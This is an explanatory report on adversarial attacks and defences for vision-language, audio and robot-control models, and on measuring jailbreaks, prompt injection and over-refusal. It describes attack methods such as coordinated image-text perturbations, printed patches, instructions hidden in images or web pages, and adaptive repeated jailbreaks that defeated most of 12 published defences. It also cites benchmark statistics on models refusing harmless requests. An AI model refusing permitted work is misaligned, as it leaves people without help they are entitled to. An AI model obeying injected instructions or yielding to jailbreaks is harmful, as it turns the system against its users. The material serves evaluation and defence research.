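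Co-Attack, an older method, coordinates its changes to the text and image. It changes the text first, then looks for an image whose vector is far from those of both the new text and the original image. For a CLIP trained on attacked images and texts, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 22.9% under Co-Attack, compared with 39.2% under the uncoordinated attack. On CIFAR-10, however, undefended CLIP still had 39.7% accuracy under Co-Attack, so the method was much weaker there than PGD on the image alone.

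*VLATTACK* (2023) attacks a model by searching for image and text changes in turn. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, 2023) uses several matching images and captions at once so that the attack transfers better to other models.

Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, drive both changes with a single loss. They train a substitute model that turns an image and a question into one vector, close to the vector of the correct answer. The attack then pushes the two vectors apart. The image part is ordinary PGD at 8/255. For the text, each position in the question holds a weighted mixture of words, say 70% "red" and 30% "dark", so that a gradient exists. The attack adjusts the weights and draws actual words from them at the end. It minimises

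$$J=\cos(r_{\text{image+question}},\,r_{\text{answer}})+\lambda_1\,(\text{lack of fluency})+\lambda_2\,(\text{change of meaning})$$

The last two terms penalise nonsense and changes of meaning but set no hard limit on them. A large enough gain in the first term can outweigh these penalties, so the text part of this attack has no fixed budget that another evaluator could match.

### Training against attacks on both inputs

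Zhou and colleagues' defence, MMCoA (multimodal contrastive adversarial training), updates both encoders. One loss matches attacked images with the original texts, the other matches original images with attacked texts, and each has a weight of 0.5. The team fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on new ImageNet images.

| Model | Clean | Image attacked | Text attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
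| CLIP | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.6% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| MMCoA | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

MMCoA scores highest in every column, including clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clean and robust accuracy can rise together when the test data resemble the training data. As with their image-only training, this depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, MMCoA lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3.7 on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet. ImageNet was the only one of the four datasets where it did not lose clean accuracy.

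Memorisation may also partly explain the text result. CIFAR-10 has ten class names, and each replaced word had ten candidates, so training could have covered nearly every altered prompt. The model's accuracy was 96.16% under the text attack and 96.17% on clean data.

To test larger shifts, they trained on ImageNet and averaged the results over 15 datasets, including ImageNet. CLIP itself scores 63.1% on clean data and 4.6% when both inputs are attacked.

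| Training images per class | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean | MMCoA, clean | MMCoA, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.3% | 62.8% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 58.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 59.0% | 53.8% | 18.5% |
| All | 54.2% | 54.6% | 22.0% |

Zhou and colleagues read this as the familiar trade-off, since clean accuracy mostly falls as robustness rises. But in the bottom row, ordinary fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, without any attacks, loses just as much clean accuracy as MMCoA does. The loss there seems to come from fitting CLIP to one dataset, as the explanation based on altering a pretrained model predicts. With 5 or 50 images per class, the attacks themselves do appear to lower clean accuracy by 5 to 6 points, although the methods may also have differed in training length.

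Robustness to text attacks did not transfer well. It rose and fell with clean accuracy on these datasets, and Zhou and colleagues say that none of the methods significantly improved this robustness.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) treats the text encoder separately, using a method called LEAF that applies FARE to text. LEAF fine-tunes the encoder so that the vector of an altered text stays close to the original vector. Users can combine this encoder with a FARE image encoder. The paper reports high accuracy under attack on either input and minimal effects on clean performance in several tasks. Training without class labels should also make the encoder less likely to memorise a fixed list of names.

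In image search, one picture can have many correct captions. In *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2026) report that attacking both images and text during training clearly beats attacking only one. They also found that pairing each image with a single caption limits the benefit, so they added more captions and images. The added pairs helped most when they were varied, stayed close to the original data, and matched well. The match matters because a new caption that doesn't fit its image can teach the model a wrong association.

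MMCoA's search results help show how much its text half adds. On COCO photographs under Co-Attack at 2/255, MMCoA ranked a correct caption first for 13.2% of images, compared with 10.9% for TeCoA and 3.9% for CLIP. When finding the image for a caption, MMCoA and TeCoA both scored 7.4%.

### Penalising sensitivity across three inputs

Some models combine video, speech and text, and an attacker may do more harm through one of them than through the others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, estimate this from a single pass through the network. They attack the features that the model extracts from each input, and limit the change to a share λ of the features' overall size. For a small change, the loss L rises by about

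$$\Delta L\approx\lambda\sum_m w_m\,\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|\,\|x_m\|$$

where x_m are the features of input m and w_m is the part of the budget spent on it. Suppose the gradient size times the feature size is 6 for video, 2 for text and 2 for audio. With λ = 0.3 and equal shares, the loss rises by 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. Spending everything on video raises it by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

The VARMAT defence adds the gradient sizes of all the inputs to the training loss. The most sensitive input contributes most to this penalty, so training reduces its sensitivity most. Penalising only the most vulnerable input worked less well, with 62.6% accuracy under PGD on one dataset instead of 68.5%.

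The next table shows, for each dataset, the existing training method that VARMAT improved most under ten steps of PGD with λ = 0.5. CMU-MOSEI tests sentiment recognition, UR-FUNNY tests humour detection, and AVMNIST tests digit recognition from images and sound.

| Dataset | Clean, without VARMAT | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | 78.8% | 79.2% | 55.8% | 68.5% |
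| UR-FUNNY | 62.5% | 63.9% | 41.2% | 59.6% |
| AVMNIST | 67.7% | 62.2% | 0.4% | 11.1% |

On AVMNIST, the gain comes with a 5.6-point drop in clean accuracy. The UR-FUNNY result calls for caution for a different reason. The task is to decide whether something is funny, so guessing may already score about 50%, and the defended model is not far above that even on clean data.

More seriously, real attackers change recordings and words rather than features. When Zhang and colleagues also attacked the raw inputs, with λ = 0.1, the CMU-MOSEI model that had kept 68.5% kept only 9.6%. VARMAT versions of the other three training methods kept between 39% and 54%. Zhang and colleagues note that some of these altered inputs may exceed natural limits, so the figures are rough, but robustness in feature space clearly does not guarantee robustness to altered inputs.

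### Six input types in one space

ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind extend CLIP's idea to inputs such as sound and thermal images by mapping every input type into one shared vector space. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, tested all three and found them fragile on every input type. To defend UniBind, they froze its encoders and added a small network, called a projection head, after the encoder for each input type. Each head first learned to copy the encoder's clean vectors, then trained on attacked inputs generated in advance at 8/255.

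They tried several losses. The table shows the one they describe as the best trade-off, which uses class labels.

| Input | UniBind, clean | UniBind at 4/255 | With head, clean | With head at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9% | 1.2% | 63.8% | 5.9% |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7% | 15.5% | 62.9% | 61.3% |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3% | 16.3% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Event camera | 12.7% | 4.8% | 14.1% | 12.0% |
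| 3D point clouds | 71.8% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Thermal images | 72.9% | 1.6% | 74.5% | 97.6% |
| Audio | 70.6% | 3.2% | 40.1% | 45.6% |

The gain on thermal images is 96.0 points, compared with the maximum of 47.3 points at 4/255 given in the abstract. Clean accuracy falls by 19 points on ImageNet, 31 on audio and 41 on point clouds, although the abstract describes "preserving or even improving" clean performance. Training with another loss kept clean ImageNet accuracy at 82.8%, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 5.3%.

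The thermal result has the same warning signs as ATAC's. Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images, and it rises with the attack budget, from 93.0% at 2/255 to 98.6% at 8/255. Liao and colleagues don't say whether the test attacks passed through the new heads, but this pattern suggests they were computed on UniBind alone. The thermal dataset has only two classes, person and background, and at 8/255 the attack makes UniBind wrong 99.8% of the time. A head that recognises attacked vectors and reverses the answer would therefore score almost 100%.

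The figures at 4/255 measure robustness only to transfer attacks, because no one has yet run APGD directly through the projection head. This better test would be easy to run, since the head is a small differentiable network.

### Audio and robots

Work on audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, often groups attacks with ordinary disturbances such as traffic noise. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) separates the two, since a model that copes with traffic noise may still fail on a sound designed to mislead it.

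*AnchorPrompt* (2026) tests a defence based on learned prompts on degraded recordings and under attack, and also reports clean accuracy. It adds random noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 decibels, where the recording has 100 times the power of the noise, to −20 decibels, where the noise has 100 times the power of the recording. It also silences between 20% and 100% of the recording. One attack adds a synthetic voice speaking a wrong answer to the recording, and the other asserts a wrong answer in a written sentence. The fully silent recording gives the guessing score, as a blank image does for questions about pictures.

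Small changes to an audio waveform are the closest equivalent to pixel attacks. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful spoken requests, tests PGD attacks on the waveform with a limit of 0.005. Against the undefended model, the requests succeeded 51.6% of the time as plain synthetic speech but 24.4% after PGD, close to the 27.2% after random noise. The paper explains that the changes made the speech harder to understand. An attacker would have done better to leave the recording unchanged, so this test is weak evidence about robustness to waveform attacks.

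Robot-control models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Attacks on them use printed patches or objects, which can have any appearance but cover only a small area. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) placed an adversarial object near a real two-armed robot. With the control model Pi0, success at grabbing a roller fell from 76% to 36%, and at adjusting a bottle from 72% to 35%. With another model, RDT, success rates on the same tasks fell from 55% to 23% and from 65% to 28%. Even when the object was in view of only one camera, success dropped by 14% to 19%.

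In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed square patch 18 centimetres wide cut a robot's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. Each figure comes from 50 trials, and both drops are far larger than the margin of error.

These results are for undefended robots. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the vision encoder so that its output for a patched image stays close to its output for the clean one, much as FARE does. They report that this reduces the failures that patches cause in simulation. An encoder trained only against pixel changes of up to 4/255 isn't prepared for patches, which can change the pixels they cover by any amount.

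### Setting budgets and scoring the whole system

Which input is weaker often depends on how much the attacker may change each one. *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* attacked CLIP on a dataset of hateful memes and concluded that images are the weaker input. In its results table, however, PGD lowered the F1 score from 75.0 to 62.34 through the image and to 62.29 through the text, a negligible difference. Even a clear gap would be weak evidence unless the limits on changing the image and the text were comparable.

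Using the same number for every input type doesn't make attack budgets comparable. Liao and colleagues applied 2/255 to all six input types, and UniBind's accuracy fell to 0% on point clouds but only to 17.0% on one video dataset. Shifting the points of a 3D shape by that amount may distort it much more than shifting the colours of a video does.

Setting the attack budget as a share of each input's size, as VARMAT does, avoids the problem of units. But if size is measured on the model's own features, the defender can influence the budget. When Zhang and colleagues penalised feature size as well as gradients, accuracy under the feature attack rose to 75.8%, close to the clean score, but accuracy under the attack on raw inputs was 7.2%. A likely reason for the gap is that smaller features also shrink the feature attack's budget.

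It is more defensible to set a separate limit for each input, based on how much it can change before people would give a different answer. The limit might then be 4/255 for an image, one synonym for a question and a certain noise level for a recording. Choosing these limits still involves judgement, so an evaluator should report results for several. It also matters whether each input has its own budget or all of them share one, because separate budgets allow the attacker more total change each time the system gains an input.

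Scores for single inputs don't determine the joint score. If a model gets 60 of 100 examples right under image attacks and 55 under text attacks, it gets between 15 and 55 right under both when they are run separately, and a coordinated attack could break any of those. The example-by-example count therefore has to include the combined attack as well as each single one. The separate scores are still needed to show where a model is weak. TeCoA's show that its text encoder needs work, while its joint score of 12.0% on ImageNet could be mistaken for a general failure.

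## What do defences against harmful requests cost in ordinary helpfulness?

An attacker may want the model to give an answer it is supposed to withhold, or take an action its user never asked for, rather than produce a wrong label or a false caption. The simplest defence is for the model to refuse, but it may then refuse harmless requests too.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the designer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party tries to turn the system against its user, for example with instructions hidden in an image or web page that the user asks the model to read. Safeguards against jailbreaks mainly risk over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Safeguards against injections mainly risk leaving tasks unfinished, because they may also block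 harmless instructions in a document, such as "please reply by Friday". Extra checks and requests for confirmation also take time.

### Why one rate is not enough

Three rates describe most of the trade-off:

- Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or planted instructions that lead to a harmful answer or action.
- False-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Evaluators often measure it on requests that look harmful, so it can be much higher than in everyday use.
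- Benign task completion is the share of ordinary tasks that the system finishes correctly with its safeguards on.

The next table shows four invented systems.

| System | Attack success | False refusals | Benign tasks completed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60% | 2% | 85% | none |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | none |
| Strict filter | 5% | 40% | 70% | 0.2 seconds |
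| Second model checks each answer | 8% | 6% | 83% | 3 seconds |

Evaluations of a defence need to measure attack success, false refusals and task completion together. A system that refuses every request gets a perfect score on attack success but is unusable. Measuring false refusals alone is not enough either, because a system can avoid them by refusing nothing. Task completion is needed as well because a system can accept every request and still do the work badly.

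Whether the strict filter is worth using also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and the filter reduces harmful answers from 60 to 5 but wrongly refuses 2% of everyday harmless requests. It then refuses about 2,000 harmless requests, or 36 for every harmful answer it prevents. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers help someone build a weapon, but probably not if they contain swear words.

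### Robust encoders and harmful prompts

A robust vision encoder might reduce harmful answers without teaching the model to refuse more often. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with 40 harmful prompts, using Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack. For each encoder and perturbation budget, they optimised an image to make the model comply, then entered it with the prompts.

The largest budget was 64/255, about a quarter of the colour range and 16 times the budget used to train the robust encoders. A change this large is easy to see, but a user who is attacking the model doesn't need to hide it. The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 40.

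| Encoder | Unaltered image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE⁴ | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With image perturbations of 64/255, replacing CLIP with FARE⁴ reduces LLaVA's harmful answers from 36 to 23. With unaltered images, LLaVA gives 12 harmful answers with CLIP and 13 with FARE⁴.

Comparing attacked images with unaltered ones separates resistance to perturbation from willingness to refuse. The attack at 64/255 adds 24 harmful answers with CLIP and only 10 with FARE⁴, so FARE⁴ makes the model more resistant to perturbation. But LLaVA gives the other 12 or 13 harmful answers without any attack. Those depend mainly on how its language model was trained, which changing the encoder doesn't affect. Even with an encoder that fully blocked the attack, LLaVA would still answer about a third of these prompts. Reducing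 that share requires refusal training or a filter, and either can cause over-refusal.

The protection also varies by subject. At 64/255, more than half of FARE⁴'s advantage comes from 13 prompts about crime. LLaVA answered 9 of these with CLIP and 2 with FARE⁴. It answered all 11 prompts in the identity category with CLIP and 9 with FARE⁴, up from 3 with FARE⁴ at 32/255.

TeCoA⁴ protects about as well as FARE⁴ in this test, so the results don't justify TeCoA⁴'s larger loss of clean performance. The test did not include harmless requests that look harmful, so it doesn't show whether FARE⁴ changes over-refusal.

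Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and say it might overestimate robustness. With 40 prompts, FARE⁴'s rate of 57.5% at 64/255 has a margin of error of about 15 points. If the attack used a single image for all 40 prompts, as their description suggests, the true margin is wider, because another run might find an image that works better on many of them.

### Toxic answers at larger budgets

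Malik and colleagues ran the same kind of attack with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset they use to provoke toxic language. The Detoxify classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring above 0.5 as toxic. The table gives the number of toxic answers.

| LLaVA's vision encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
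| FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder pretrained on attacked web images, gives between 46% and 62% fewer toxic answers than CLIP. FARE⁴ does well at the two smaller attack budgets, but gives more toxic answers than undefended CLIP at 128/255.

CLIP gave fewer answers under attack at 128/255 than the 573 it gave at 16/255. A larger budget cannot make a model safer, so the attack at 128/255 was not at full strength, and CLIP's count there should be at least 573. That reduces FARE⁴'s disadvantage at 128/255 from 85 answers to at most 53, but a stronger attack might raise both counts.

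The results have no row for unaltered images, so we can't separate resistance from refusal as in the smaller test. If the adversarially tuned model gives 180 toxic answers with an ordinary photograph, the attack at 16/255 adds almost nothing, but if it gives 20, the attack causes most of the toxic answers. The count rises only from 196 to 261 while the budget grows eightfold. This hints at a high starting level, but the count would also rise slowly if the attack had stopped improving.

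Toxic language is also a poor measure of harmful help. Polite, accurate instructions for a crime might get a low toxicity score, and so might gibberish. Of the 573 toxic answers with CLIP at 16/255, the classifier marked 443 as obscene and only 33 as threats. At 64/255, it marked 20 answers as threats with CLIP and between 18 and 24 with the other encoders, so the robust encoders had almost no effect on the number of threats.

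### A cost that clean photographs miss

Robust encoders make a model less helpful mostly by making it give more wrong answers. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image, Malik and colleagues measured an F1 score of 86.4 with CLIP, 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 77.1 with FARE⁴. Adversarial instruction tuning raised AdvXLCLIP-L's score to 84.8.

The losses can be much larger on poor photographs. The same group applied 15 kinds of ordinary damage to images, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. They measured how much of its CIDEr score on COCO captions each model lost between the mildest and most severe levels.

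| Damage | CLIP | FARE⁴ | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Motion blur | 22% | 61% | 47% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

Robust encoders handle compression better than CLIP, but fog and low contrast harm them far more. The differences are smaller on VQAv2 questions, where the losses in fog are 8% for CLIP, 21% for FARE⁴ and 18% for AdvXLCLIP-L. Correct guesses may make the losses on VQAv2 smaller.

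Malik and colleagues emphasise that AdvXLCLIP-L copes better than the older robust encoders, which is mostly true. The comparison with CLIP matters more to someone deciding whether to replace CLIP. A clean score measured on good photographs would seriously understate how much accuracy an outdoor camera would lose in bad weather.

### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Refusal training and filters need a direct test of over-refusal. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MOSSBench*, built one from 300 harmless questions about images, with 100 for each of three triggers:

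- Exaggerated risk: something in the picture looks dangerous but isn't, such as a model dinosaur in an exhibit.
- Negated harm: the picture shows something harmful in order to oppose it, such as a poster against domestic violence.
- Counterintuitive interpretation: the request is harmful only on an absurd reading. In one example, a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

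Language models drafted the scenarios and people filtered them. For 9% of the samples, most of the five annotators still thought an AI system could not answer without providing harmful content. If those samples stayed in the benchmark, a refusal rate of a few per cent is not necessarily a fault.

Li and colleagues tested 20 models and model interfaces. People judged the refusals in the table.

| Model | Exaggerated risk | Negated harm | Counterintuitive | Average |
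|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, website | 46% | 95% | 88% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, API | 4% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, API | 30% | 31% | 43% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, API | 14% | 8% | 2% | 8.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% | 4% | 6% | 6.7% |

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current products. They are still useful for understanding how over-refusal arises and how to measure it.

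Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate was 46 percentage points higher on its website than through its API, the interface that programmers use. With 300 questions, the margin of error for each rate is only about 5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the websites had stricter policies and extra image filters, but they could not check this. API tests can be a poor guide to over-refusal in the product that most people use.

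The type of trigger made a large difference to how often commercial models refused. Across the 11 commercial entries, the average refusal rate was 38% for negated harm, 37% for counterintuitive interpretation and 23% for exaggerated risk. For the nine open models, all three averages were between 7% and 10%.

### Do safer models have to refuse more?

Li and colleagues also tested whether models would refuse their harmless requests once explicit malice was added. Models that refused more of the harmful versions tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. This correlation resembles the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but the models differ in many ways that could also explain it. Li and colleagues call the result preliminary and warn that the harmful set is too narrow to serve as a safety test by itself.

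A better-controlled experiment changed only the system prompt, the instructions that Gemini 1.5 Pro receives before each conversation. Instructions that emphasised safety clearly increased refusals of harmless requests, while instructions about helpfulness or careful scrutiny had little effect. So a safeguard can directly cause over-refusal. To judge whether the extra caution was worth it, we would also need to know how many more harmful requests the model refused.

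A low refusal rate on harmless requests does not by itself show that a model avoids the trade-off. Li and colleagues interpret the GPT models' low rates as a sign that they recognise harmful requests more precisely. But mPLUG-Owl2, an open model, refused only 0.7% of the harmless requests, and open models had generally received little multimodal safety training. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 6.7%, and in the FARE test it also answered 12 of 40 harmful prompts with an unaltered image. The two tests used different prompts, but together they give a better picture of LLaVA than either does alone.

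To find out why the models refused, Li and colleagues studied how Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro handled 30 refused requests. About 35% of the models' image descriptions were faulty, and some mistakes made a picture seem more dangerous, such as mistaking a toy gun for a real one. Giving the models a correct description resolved many of the refusals triggered by exaggerated risk. For the other two triggers, the models mostly still refused even when given a correct description and told what the user wanted. Better vision would therefore fix only some over-refusal, and the rest comes from how the models decide what is safe to answer.

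This suggests one way a robust encoder could still increase over-refusal. FARE⁴ loses some fine detail, so a model using it might mistake more toys for weapons. Running MOSSBench on LLaVA with each encoder would test this.

Li and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if the answer was wrong, so a low refusal rate does not mean high task completion. Their automatic judge, GPT-4V, also tended to understate the differences between models. It gave mPLUG-Owl2 a refusal rate of 10% where human raters found 0.7%, and Claude 3 Sonnet 55% where they found 65.3%. The human raters agreed with one another 97.8% of the time, so most of these discrepancies are probably GPT-4V's errors.

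### One attempt or a hundred

A jailbreaker who fails can try again. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. But an average of 2% could also mean that 2% of harmful requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case the success rate stays at 2% however often the attacker repeats them. Real systems probably fall in between, so evaluators have to measure success after different numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the first-attempt rate.

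The formula also doesn't account for attackers who learn from a refusal and change their next attempt. Tests with a fixed list of attacks don't capture this, so they can greatly overstate protection. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences for language models, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

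A service can limit an attacker's attempts by suspending users after several refusals, but false refusals then do more harm. Suppose a nurse asks 50 harmless questions about overdoses, and the model has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing each one. If the service suspends accounts after five refusals, she has a 57% chance of losing hers.

The same details matter when a developer reports tests of malicious instructions hidden in images or on screens. A 1% attack success rate is weak evidence of safety if each of 200 stored images was tried once, but much stronger evidence if an attacker made 100 attempts and adapted to each failure. The report should give the number of attempts, say whether the attacker could adapt, and state how many ordinary tasks the system completed with the same safeguards on. Both the attack success rate and the task score need to come from the system with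 safeguards, because users can't combine the security of that system with the task performance of one without them.
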